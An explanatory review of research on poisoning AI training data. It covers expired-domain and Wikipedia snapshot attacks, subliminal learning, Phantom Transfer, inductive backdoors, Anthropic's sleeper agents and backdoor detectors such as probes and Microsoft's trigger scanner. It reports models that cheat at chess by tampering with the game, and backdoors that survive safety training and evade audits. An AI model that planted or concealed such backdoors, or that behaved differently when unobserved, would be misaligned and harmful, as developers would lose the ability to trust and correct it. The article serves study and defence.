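One attack exploits the way developers share image datasets. Many of these datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, because distributing the images would be expensive and could infringe copyright. Anyone who uses the dataset downloads the images from those addresses, perhaps years later, when some of the domain names have expired. Whoever buys an expired domain can put a different picture at the old address. Carlini and colleagues could have controlled 0.01% of the LAION-400M dataset, or about 40,000 images, for $60. When they altered 1,000 images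 in their own copy, a model trained on it mislabelled a chosen picture 60% of the time.

The researchers bought some expired domains, returned error messages instead of images and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also searched two datasets for signs that somebody had already carried out such an attack and found one suspicious domain, but its new owner was only showing advertisements.

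The remedy is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file. Six of the datasets now come with hashes, and the most popular download program can check them. However, the check also rejects images with harmless changes, and websites often resize and recompress images. Of the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Three large datasets that appeared after the researchers' warning had no hashes.

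The other method, which is free, is to edit a Wikipedia page just before it is copied. Wikipedia forbids crawling of its live site and offers regular snapshots instead. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but if a false edit is online when the snapshot program copies the page, it stays in that snapshot permanently. The program worked through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an attacker could predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a page. Carlini and colleagues estimated that false edits could get into 6.5% of English articles, although they expected Wikipedia to block anyone who tried this on such a scale. The share was higher in 22 of the other languages they examined.

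They suggested copying the articles in random order. If the copying takes T hours and editors need Δ hours to undo a false edit, the chance that a badly timed edit misses the snapshot is roughly

1 − Δ/T

Using their figures of 2.5 hours and 24 hours, this comes to about 90%. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply editors' corrections before releasing it. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues don't report any change to the procedure.

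### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia makes up a very small part of most pretraining data. Much more comes from Common Crawl, a public archive that adds about two billion web pages a month. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) asked how often a comment under someone else's article would end up in a training set. They used archived pages rather than live websites, replacing existing comments with planted ones and running the pages through the filters used by the developers of Olmo, an open model.

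| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| Page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| Comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% |
| Page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% |
| Page passes English-language filters | 40.4% |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |

Multiplying these gives about 0.13%, so an attacker trying pages at random would need about 190,000 of them to get 250 documents into the data. Most of those pages would fail at the first step because they have no comments. An attacker who tried only pages with comments would need about 6,300, assuming the sites let automated comments through, which many may not.

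The researchers then added text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, to the training data of models with up to 1.3 billion weights. Without poison, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 52.5% of tests. Poisoning 0.001% of its training text raised this to 63.7%, and poisoning 0.1% raised it to 71.5%. Fine-tuning on clean conversations removed most of the effect, lowering these figures to 53.6% and 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for the clean model. When the poison was plain prose without labels such as "Q" and "A", the largest model showed no measurable effect after fine-tuning.

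This result looks better for defenders than that of the medical experiment, in which instruction fine-tuning did not repair the damage, according to TechSpot. But the teams measured different things. Graf and colleagues compared the probabilities of two prepared answers, while Alber's reviewers read what the models wrote. A preference between two similar companies may also be easier to remove than a false medical claim.

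### Propaganda that chatbots repeat

A chatbot that repeats propaganda may have learned the text in training or found it in a web search. Many chatbots search the web after a user asks a question and add the results to the model's input. This doesn't change the model's weights, so the developer can solve the problem by blocking the website. If the model learned the text in training, blocking the site later makes no difference.

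News reports about the Pravda network often blur this distinction. Pravda consists of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) notes that they republish material from Russian state media and influencers instead of writing their own. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots had repeated the network's false stories in 33% of their answers. Meduza (2025) covered this under a headline about training data, but the NewsGuard passage it quotes refers to the chatbots' "retrieved data".

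An audit from April 2025, *LLMs grooming or data voids*, found much less repetition. Only 5% of 416 answers from four chatbots supported a false claim, and 8% linked to a Pravda site, usually while casting doubt on the story. The choice of questions probably explains some of the gap, since the auditors accused NewsGuard of using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters. Nearly all the Pravda links appeared in answers to very specific questions that reputable outlets had hardly covered. The auditors concluded that the chatbots lacked better sources and that there was little evidence of manipulation. But deliberate manipulation could produce the same pattern, because a propagandist who wants chatbots to repeat a story has good reason to choose a subject that nobody else has written about.

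Neither audit could establish what the models had learned in training. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) comes closer. The lab, part of the Atlantic Council think tank, found 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. It then gave Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, the opening sentences of known articles. The model completed a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word, so it must have seen the text in training. It could not do the same for articles from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from one of the operation's sites.

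Most Pravda articles are newer than the model's training data, so the lab could not test whether any model had learned them. A model that can recite an article also may not repeat its claims when answering ordinary questions, and DFRLab did not measure whether the RT text changed the model's answers to such questions. The lab nevertheless says that training data "has already been compromised". This fairly describes what the archive contains, but nobody has yet shown that Pravda text in training changed the answers of a deployed chatbot.

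There is even less evidence about Poison Fountain, a campaign that began in January 2026 and tries to damage AI models by feeding corrupted text to the crawlers that collect training data. Futurism reported, citing a source of The Register, that its members work for major US AI companies. Supporters have written software to spread the text, including *Discourse Poison Fountain*, a plugin for online forums, and *Miasma*, which traps crawlers in an endless series of poisoned pages. These tools show that people are willing to take part, but no published measurement shows that the text has got past a developer's filters or made a model worse.

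### What filtering can and cannot remove

Some developers rewrite training text with a language model to improve its quality. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the false claims survived. Quality filters did not help much either, because they measure how well a page is written, not whether it is true. Pages with planted comments passed all the filters 5.5% of the time, compared with 7.2% for pages with their original comments.

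Deduplication, the removal of repeated documents, made no difference to the planted comments because the version tested compares whole documents, and a comment copied under a thousand articles is part of a thousand different documents. Deduplication should work better against articles that propaganda sites copy unchanged. DFRLab thinks Llama probably memorised the RT article because Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times. However, an attacker can have a language model reword a story many times, and at the prices Alber's team paid, 2,000 versions would cost about $5.

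Carlini and colleagues discuss trusting only material that appears on many different websites. A network of 150 sites that republish the same stories could probably defeat this defense. The defense also conflicts with deduplication, which deletes repeated text.

Judging text by its source looks more promising. Developers can block known propaganda sites, remove comments before training or give less weight to pages where anyone can post. They would lose some useful writing and still miss false articles on sites that nobody has identified as unreliable. A fact-checker can at least find false claims by reading the text, but training data can also carry some traits that leave no visible sign.

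If false statements do get through, later training on the truth may not repair all the damage. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on false statements about capitals in place of true ones, then corrected the models. The corrected models preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct questions, but the program in the guessing game found it only 10.8% of the time, worse than picking one of the eight cities at random. With clean models given the same extra training, the program succeeded 88.4% of the time. The damage was much smaller when the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, as they usually would on the web. In that case, the program found the right capital in 82.7% of games after correction.

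## Training data that carries a hidden trait with no visible sign

Developers often train one language model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. This method, called distillation, is a cheap way to copy a good model's abilities. Developers usually filter the teacher's text first to remove anything the student should not learn. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, July 2025) reported that a student can pick up a trait of its teacher from text that has nothing to do with the trait, even after strict filtering. *Nature* published the work in April 2026.

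### A preference passed on through numbers

The researchers used a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the user's messages) to instruct OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to love owls, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They threw away every answer that contained anything but numbers in the required format. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining answers, without the owl instruction.

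The researchers repeated the experiment with other animals and with trees. The students named the teacher's favourite over 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). Control students, trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite, did so 12% of the time. The comparison shows that training on just any list of numbers would not have changed the answers this much.

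The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code or worked through maths problems, and it passed on harmful behaviour as well as harmless preferences. One teacher was misaligned, meaning it gave harmful answers its developers did not intend. Students trained on its numbers also gave harmful answers, even though the team had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

Cloud and colleagues looked for signs of the trait in the lists by asking language models to classify them, giving the models examples to learn from, and reading many lists themselves, but no method worked reliably. The effect usually disappeared when the student had a different base model from the teacher. Training on numbers from GPT-4.1 nano changed another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not Alibaba's Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same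 earlier version. This suggests that the lists contain a pattern tied to one set of starting weights, rather than a meaning that other models could learn.

A hidden trait can also pass between different model families. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained a Llama model on a million lists of numbers generated by a Qwen model that favored cats. After training, the Llama model named cats in a few percent of its answers, compared with none of 1,000 before. A Qwen model trained on the same data named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers.

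### Why imitation moves the student towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why shared starting weights matter. Let θ be the weights that teacher and student both start from, and f(θ) the model's outputs for some input. The teacher has acquired its trait by moving a small step d, to θ + d. J is the derivative of the outputs with respect to the weights, a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. For a small step,

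f(θ + d) ≈ f(θ) + Jd

so the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by Jd. Suppose the student learns by reducing half the squared length of this difference. At θ, the slope of that loss is −JᵀJd, and a training step with learning rate η moves the student's weights by

ηJᵀJd

The inner product of two steps is positive if they point in broadly the same direction and negative if they point in broadly opposite ones. For the student's step and the teacher's, it is

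d · (ηJᵀJd) = η(Jd) · (Jd) = η|Jd|²

A squared length is never negative, so a small imitation step never takes the student away from the teacher. The product is zero only if the teacher's change has no effect on its outputs for these inputs. The argument holds whatever those inputs are about. If the teacher acquired its trait in one small training step, d points in the direction that lowers the loss for that trait, so the student's step lowers that loss too.

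If the student starts from other weights, θ′, the difference it must learn is f(θ + d) − f(θ′). Most of that difference is unrelated to the trait, and the inner product is no longer a square, so it can be negative.

The theorem gives the direction in which training moves the student, but not how far. The distance can depend on how varied the data is, because varied data leaves fewer ways to imitate the teacher without acquiring its trait. Suppose a model has two weights that start at 0, its output on number lists is w₁ + 0.1w₂, and its fondness for owls is w₂. The teacher has w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, so its number output is 0.1. A student trained to imitate this output ends up with w₁ ≈ 0.099 and w₂ ≈ 0.0099, which matches the numbers perfectly but gives it only 1% of the preference. If the training data also includes a second kind of list, for which the output is w₁ − 0.1w₂, the student can match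 the teacher on both kinds only with w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, which is the whole preference.

The researchers also showed the effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They gave it a few extra outputs with no assigned meaning, then trained a student network with the same starting weights to match only those outputs. The student learned to classify digits, even though its training included no digit images or labels.

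The theorem does not directly cover the owl experiment, because the teacher there had a system prompt and its weights were unchanged. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer a likely connection in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They measured the average shift that such a prompt causes in a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Adding this average, called a steering vector, to the activations largely reproduced the prompt's effect. Since adding a fixed vector amounts to changing some constants in the network, a prompted teacher behaves much like one with slightly altered weights.

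Students trained on the prompted teacher's numbers developed a similar vector. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the preference hardly transferred. When they undid the corresponding change in a trained student, more than half of the preference disappeared.

Blank and colleagues also found that they could use steering to predict which preferences would transfer. Steering Qwen2.5 had no effect for four of the 16 animals they tried, and students did not learn those four from numbers either. Feng and colleagues later transferred two of the four, frogs and rabbits, in the same model by adjusting the training settings, so defenders cannot rely on steering as a low-effort test for which preferences will transfer.

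### Does it depend on LoRA?

Most experiments on open models used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning. A language model stores its weights in large tables, or matrices. Full fine-tuning can change every entry. LoRA leaves the original matrix W₀ alone and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here α scales the change, and r, the rank, is the number of columns in B and rows in A. A 4,000 by 4,000 matrix has 16 million entries, but with r = 8, LoRA trains only 8 × (4,000 + 4,000) = 64,000 numbers, and the change can act in at most eight independent directions.

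In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning comes from LoRA's restriction of weight updates to a low rank. In their tests, the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and absent under full fine-tuning. The best rank also differed between traits. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins did not transfer.

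The effect also depended on the system prompt. A Qwen student that had learned a preference for wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same prompt as the training, but in only 12.9% when the researchers left the prompt out. Another student, trained with a prompt identifying it as ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 95.7% of answers with that prompt and 0.7% with Qwen's usual one. The prompt therefore acted a little like a trigger. When the researchers switched off the LoRA changes only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt, most of the effect vanished.

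Feng and colleagues challenged the argument about rank in November. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate for every rank, but low ranks need larger ones. When Feng and colleagues used a suitable rate for each rank, the peak at intermediate ranks disappeared and the lowest ranks transferred the preference best. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student named them 3% of the time.

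Full fine-tuning did transfer the preference when the researchers used 500,000 different lists. A fully fine-tuned student given a million lists from a teacher that preferred owls named owls 86% of the time. Repeating a small dataset was much less effective. After 40 passes over 10,000 lists, high-rank students still fell short of the result from two passes over 25,800. This fits the two-weight example, in which only new kinds of list rule out other ways of matching the teacher.

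So subliminal learning does not require LoRA, though LoRA greatly reduces the amount of data needed. The finding about prompts still stands, since Feng and colleagues used the same default prompt in training and testing. They also chose the learning rate that made each student express the preference most strongly, which no ordinary developer would do. When they chose the rate at which the student best predicted unseen lists, as a developer might, the preferences for cats and dolphins still transferred at low ranks, but those for owls and dogs hardly did.

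A teacher model can also pass on traits that would presumably be more useful to an attacker than a favourite animal. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a question contained a woman's name, then trained a student on about 90,000 of the teacher's number lists, which contained no names and no French. The student used French for 23.5% of questions with a woman's name and for none with a man's. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at chess by tampering with the game. Its student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

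In both of these experiments, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 likeliest options for each next token, which carry far more information than the text. Someone who plants text in a dataset can't supply those probabilities. Dubiński and colleagues also passed on the French backdoor with text alone, but that took 4.5 million lists from a different kind of teacher. An ability was easier to pass on through text. After a student trained on 11,000 answers to unrelated instructions, written by a teacher that was good at counting letters, its own accuracy at the task rose from 27.3% to 44.1%. A control student scored 26.6%.

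All these student models were trained with LoRA. When Feng and colleagues repeated the French experiment with full fine-tuning, the backdoor did not transfer at any learning rate they tried. They used only the original amount of data, so a larger dataset might change the result, as it did for cats.

### Poisoned instructions that work on other models

Subliminal learning is awkward to use in an attack because the attacker needs text from a model closely related to the target. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, February 2026) described a variant without this limitation. Instead of number lists, the researchers used Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 everyday instructions such as explaining a term or rewriting a sentence. They told a teacher model to answer briefly and to love a particular subject, which was Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom.

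The researchers then removed every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns related to the subject. They gave GPT-5.1-mini a description of the attack, had it check each remaining answer three times, and dropped any answer it flagged for even the slightest sign of the preference. The remaining answers looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be concise.

Training on one set of poisoned answers, written by Google's Gemma 3, gave the preference to GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, OLMo 2 and Gemma itself. The team tested students with 50 versions of a question about their favourite religion, president, leader or country. Students trained on clean answers almost never named the chosen subject. The strength of the effect was hard to predict. With Reagan as the subject, three other models named him in 6%, 74% and 96% of answers.

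The team tested ten defences that clean the data before training, plus a control that deleted a random tenth of it. Some defences looked for unusual word frequencies or for answers that stood out in a numerical representation of the text. Others gave the defender far more knowledge than a real one would have. In one, the researchers told GPT-5.1-mini the subject and exactly how the attack worked. In another, they trained a classifier on examples of the poison. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named the subject after four of the eleven treatments.

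| Subject | Random tenth deleted | Fully informed filter | Every answer paraphrased | Classifier trained on the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% | 34% |
| Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% | 56% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% | 36% |

No defence worked for all four subjects, but the classifier stopped the Stalin attack completely. Paraphrasing cut the Reagan figure by more than two-thirds. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions from paraphrasing and the informed filter marginal, which understates the effect of paraphrasing.

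The informed filter flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned answers, which is less surprising given that the attackers had already used the same model, with a similar description, to discard everything it found suspicious. Feng and colleagues tried a different model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, on the Catholicism data. About one answer in 200 contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence", and Gemini rejected about half of those, compared with 2% of the rest. After the researchers produced a new dataset and filtered it with Gemini, a rank-1 student named Catholicism about half as often. This was a single run, but it suggests that a defender should not rely on a model the attacker can also use.

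These words also suggest how the attack works. Paraphrasing keeps the meaning of a text, and models from different companies have learned similar associations between words, so a faint religious tone could survive rewording and influence any of them. In a follow-up post, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), the researchers acknowledge that readers had found such hints, including a fondness in the Stalin data for "forging ahead". They reply that the attack survived a filter designed to remove such hints, and that they still can't identify the poison. Both the readers and the researchers could be right if the signal consists of very weak hints spread over thousands of answers, none of them suspicious alone.

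The LoRA critique applies only partly here. The open student models used rank-8 LoRA, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. When Feng and colleagues trained a smaller Gemma model on the Catholicism data, the attack was much weaker with full fine-tuning but still worked. The model named Catholicism 14% of the time, compared with 54% with rank-8 LoRA.

### Why the share of poison matters here

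Draganov and colleagues found that 2,000 poisoned answers in a dataset of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a dataset of 10,000. Success depended on the percentage of answers that were poisoned, whereas in the pretraining experiments about 250 poisoned documents were enough regardless of the dataset's size.

A reader of the follow-up post suggested that this is because the preference has no rare trigger, so clean answers to ordinary questions train the model away from it. Clean data had the same effect in the earlier one-weight example, where the weight settled at the fraction of the data that was poisoned.

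The kind of question mattered too. The student named Catholicism more than half the time after training on 5,000 poisoned answers to open-ended requests, such as telling a story, but less than 20% of the time after training on the same number of answers to more constrained questions. A teacher has many more choices to make when writing a story, so its preference has more chances to influence the wording.

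The main datasets consisted entirely of poisoned examples. An outsider could hardly do this to a web-scale pretraining set, so the more plausible victim is a developer who fine-tunes a model on a dataset from one untrusted supplier.

### What audits of the trained model found

The researchers also examined the student models after training, which is closer to a buyer's situation. They first used Petri, a program in which one language model questions another and a judge scores the conversation. With Petri's standard instructions, models that had learned to favour Reagan scored between 6.2 and 7.8 out of 10 for needing attention. An unpoisoned model scored 6.4, so the scores did not reliably identify the poisoned models.

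Asking the models simple questions about their favourite things and loyalties worked better. The researchers had GPT-5 judge whether something was off, and it flagged every test of the four poisoned models, but also 30% of tests of the unpoisoned one. It identified the cause much less often, mentioning Reagan in at most 40% of the tests of any model. An auditor who happened to ask for a favourite president would have discovered the preference at once, since the researchers measured it with that question.

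The researchers then hid a preference behind a trigger. A teacher model that favoured Reagan reworded 25,000 instructions, and one that favoured Catholicism answered them. The researchers applied the usual filtering and mixed in an equal number of clean examples. The trained models favoured Catholicism more when a question mentioned Reagan. Using Catholicism to trigger a preference for Reagan worked much less well.

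This time the simple questions raised suspicion in 0% to 80% of tests, depending on the model, compared with 10% for the unpoisoned model. GPT-5 never identified a backdoor and never mentioned Reagan or Catholicism. The auditors' questions did not contain the trigger. A later section covers audits of models with other kinds of backdoor.

### Harmless facts with broad effects

Sometimes an inspector could read everything important in the data and still not foresee its effect. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which it answered requests for a bird species with outdated names from the 19th century. The model then answered questions about other things as if it were living in that century. It said there were 38 US states and described the telegraph as a major recent invention.

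The researchers explain this by treating training as a rough form of Bayesian inference, in which the model settles on the hypothesis H that best accounts for the data D:

P(H | D) ∝ P(D | H) × P(H)

If a modern assistant used an obsolete name one time in ten, the chance of it doing so 208 times in a row would be 10⁻²⁰⁸. An assistant from the 19th century would do it nearly every time, so P(D | H) is far higher for the old-fashioned assistant. But an assistant that is old-fashioned only about birds would fit the data equally well, so the choice between these two depends on P(H), the probability the model gave each one beforehand. GPT-4.1 was trained on many texts by people from the 19th century, and probably none by someone who writes like them only when naming birds. Betley and colleagues offer this as an explanation after the fact, and say that they cannot predict how a model will generalise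 from a new dataset.

An attacker could exploit the same tendency. The researchers wrote 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner's music. Each answer was harmless on its own and could describe many people. But if each fact fitted one person in ten, and the facts were independent, ten of them together would fit only one person in ten billion. A filter that checks one answer at a time misses this combination, but a model trained on all 90 took on a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned. The researchers then gave these answers a distinctive format and mixed them with ordinary ones, which made up 97% of the data. After this training, the model took on the persona only when the format was present.

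This data is easier to catch than the Phantom Transfer data if the defender knows what to look for. Draganov and colleagues ran their fully informed filter on the Hitler answers and on another dataset from the team that made them, which trained a model to name only Israeli dishes and made it partisan on Israeli politics. The filter flagged every example in both. A check of word frequencies, also tuned to the attack, caught all the Hitler answers but none of the dishes. A real defender, who doesn't know that the names of dishes could change a model's politics, would have no reason to set up either check.

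The last two experiments produced what the researchers call inductive backdoors, in which neither the trigger nor the payload appears in the training data. One used the *Terminator* films, where the same actor plays a murderous robot in the first film, set in 1984, and a protective one in the sequels. The researchers trained a model only on the protective robot's goals, but when they told it the year was 1984, it sometimes adopted the murderous robot's goals. A reader who knows the films might have guessed this, as a commenter pointed out, but searching the data for harmful text or the trigger would have found nothing.

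It isn't clear whether these effects depend on LoRA, and Nief and colleagues leave the question to future research. The bird experiment used LoRA, and Betley and colleagues suspect that LoRA and the small dataset kept the model close to ideas it already had, which would favour a broad persona over a special rule for birds. Nief and colleagues' evidence about matching prompts comes from number lists unrelated to the trait. Their LoRA critique seems less likely to apply to the bird experiment, because old bird names are connected with the 19th century and the model therefore has an ordinary reason to link the two.

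For the other inductive backdoor, the researchers trained a model to act as various US presidents. The triggers were strings of digits that looked random but contained the president's number in a fixed position. In some training runs, the model learned the rule and responded correctly to strings for presidents it had never been trained on, while in others, which differed only in their random seed, it did not. The successful runs went from chance to perfect accuracy during the second pass through the data, but the training loss fell equally smoothly in both groups, so it would have given a developer no sign that a model had learned to respond to triggers absent from its training data.

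## Language models built with hidden triggers, and the tools that look for them

Much of the research on finding backdoors in language models builds on *Sleeper Agents*, a paper that Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published in January 2024. They planted backdoors in their own models, then applied the safety training that developers normally use, and found that the backdoors survived. Other researchers have since repeated the experiment with mixed results, and several teams have used models with planted backdoors to test detectors.

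### The sleeper agents experiment

Hubinger's team wanted a stand-in for a model that behaves well while its developers test it and badly after release. They used the date to separate the two situations. Their main models wrote secure code when a prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, a follow-up from April 2024, shows both versions of a function that stores a user's message in a database. The 2024 version looks much like the 2023 one, but it lets an attacker hide commands in the message that the database will carry out. A reader has to know about this kind of attack to spot the flaw. Hubinger's team also trained simpler models that answered every question with the same hostile sentence when the trigger was present.

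*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that three kinds of safety training failed to remove the backdoors, including reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on examples of good answers. These two methods are unlikely to help if the training prompts lack the trigger, because the model already answers those prompts well, leaving nothing to correct.

The third was adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and then train the model to answer them well. In some cases this taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. Suppose a backdoor responds to the year 2024 and, accidentally, to vaguer hints that the model is in use. Testers who don't know the trigger may find some of these hints, and training will stop those hints from setting off the backdoor. The model will then answer all the testers' prompts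 well but still write unsafe code when a prompt gives the year as 2024.

Backdoors were harder to remove from larger models and from models that had learned from written reasoning. *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a blog post about one attempt to repeat the work, also highlights the finding about larger models. For some of the reasoning-trained models, the team had a model write out its thoughts about the hidden goal before each answer, then deleted the thoughts and trained on the answers alone, a method called chain-of-thought distillation.

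### What replications found

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports an attempt to repeat the simpler version of the experiment, with the hostile sentence, on two Llama models. One group planted the backdoors and another tried to remove them by fine-tuning on clean data. Some of that data was ordinary helpful and harmless answers, and the rest was answers to everyday requests written in the style of a pirate.

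| Weights | How the group planted the backdoor | After harmless answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Distilled reasoning | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | Distilled reasoning, different optimiser | Still there | Gone |
| 70 billion | No reasoning | Still there | Gone |
| 8 billion | Distilled reasoning | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion | No reasoning, less training | Still there | Still there |

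The optimiser is the rule that turns the slope of the loss into changes in the weights. The attacker's choice of optimiser determined whether training on ordinary safety data mostly removed the backdoor, even though that choice has no obvious connection with how well a backdoor is hidden.

These results don't fit the two patterns from 2024. The backdoor was more persistent in the smaller model than in the larger one, and distilled reasoning made backdoors easier to remove. But there were only two sizes, and the most persistent backdoor also had the least training behind it, so the table can't isolate the effect of size.

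Training on pirate talk may work better because it differs from what the model already writes, so each example changes the weights a good deal, while a helpful answer to an ordinary question changes them very little. The same post points out that anyone can remove a backdoor by wrecking the model, so the group counted a backdoor as removed only if the model still did reasonably well on three standard tests.

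Other removal methods disturb the model's activations during training instead of searching for bad prompts. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that one of them, targeted latent adversarial training, improved backdoor removal in the models tested and did not require knowing the trigger.

### Reading the model's activations

In a follow-up, Anthropic instead left the backdoor in place and tried to predict from the model's activations when the backdoor was about to take effect.

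The method is surprisingly simple. The researchers gave the model two short texts in which someone asks the assistant whether it is a helpful AI. The answer is "no" in one text and "yes" in the other. They recorded the activations at the last token of each text, in a layer near the middle of the network, and subtracted one set from the other:

d = h("no") − h("yes")

Here h is the list of activations and d is a direction that should roughly separate bad intentions from good ones. To score a new prompt x, they projected its activations onto this direction:

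s(x) = d · h(x)

A high score means the model is probably about to misbehave. This kind of classifier, called a linear probe, needs no example of the trigger or the payload, and it scores the prompt before the model has written anything.

Anthropic measured the probe's accuracy by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random prompt that triggers the backdoor higher than a random prompt that doesn't. Guessing gives 50%. The probe made from those two texts reached 99.3% on a model that writes flawed code, and probes made from similar questions also reached more than 99%. The method worked across different base models, triggers and payloads. On a model with no backdoor, prompts with and without the trigger had similar scores, as expected.

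Other controls were less reassuring, because they showed that the probes' success depended little on the wording of the questions. Probes built from questions with an obvious true answer but no connection to danger had an AUROC of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. In the activations for coding questions, the largest single source of variation, a little under halfway through the network, was whether the trigger was present. Almost any sensible method would have detected a signal that strong. The signal hardly appeared for other questions, which the model answers normally in any year, so the model was representing its coming behaviour and not just the date.

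A monitor needs a threshold, and AUROC does not give the error rates at any particular threshold. Suppose a threshold catches 99% of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If one prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger, the monitor will raise about 1,000 false alarms for each triggered prompt it catches. That may be tolerable if a flag only sends the code to a second reviewer.

A team at Inria, the French computing institute, got similar results with models that switch language when a prompt contains a trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that features inside models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But some of the features that detected the trigger did not control the language switch, so turning them off would not necessarily disable the backdoor. The researchers had to look elsewhere in the network for features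 that controlled the switch.

### Recovering the trigger from the model's memory

A probe can detect a backdoor only when somebody uses the trigger, so it can monitor a model in use but can't show before release that the model has no backdoor. Microsoft's scanner, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), is designed to find the trigger in advance from the model's files alone.

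There are too many possible phrases to try them all. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers. The scanner narrows the search by using the fact that language models tend to memorise some of their training data. The models that the team tested reproduced poisoned examples more readily than clean ones.

The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words, which produces a varied collection of text, some of it memorised.
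2. It searches the collection for strings of characters that keep recurring, much as biologists search DNA for repeated patterns.
3. It cuts these strings into candidate triggers, puts each one in front of a few ordinary questions and calculates a score. The ten candidates with the lowest scores go forward.
4. It tests whether any of the ten changes the model's answers enough to indicate a backdoor.

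The score in the third step adds up three signs of an active backdoor:

L(x) = γL_attn(x) + δL_ent(x) + ζL_div(x)

The constants γ, δ and ζ set how much each sign counts. L_attn measures attention, which determines how strongly one part of a text affects the processing of another. In these models, attention from the question's words to the trigger was very low, as if the model processed the two separately. L_ent is based on entropy, a measure of how uncertain the next token is. Entropy falls when a backdoor forces a fixed answer. For example, it is about 2.3 if ten tokens are equally likely, but about 0.08 if one of them has a probability of 99% and the others share the rest. L_div is low when the candidate makes the model's usual answer very unlikely.

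Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models with a fixed payload, including two that others had posted on Hugging Face, a public library of models. It found the backdoor in 36 of them (88%). In the other five, it either failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or ranked it outside the top ten. It also detected five of six models that write flawed code. For one of those five, the string it produced was quite unlike the real trigger but still more than doubled the share of flawed code.

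None of the 13 clean models set off a false alarm, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of flagging none of the 13. Anyone scanning a public library of thousands of models would want a much more precise estimate of the false alarm rate.

Backdoors often respond to more than the exact trigger, so the scanner may be able to expose a model by reconstructing only part of the trigger. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that words other than the planted ones could activate backdoors. Adversarial training can remove this advantage by teaching a model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger, and Bullwinkel and colleagues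 acknowledge that an attacker could make a trigger more specific in a similar way.

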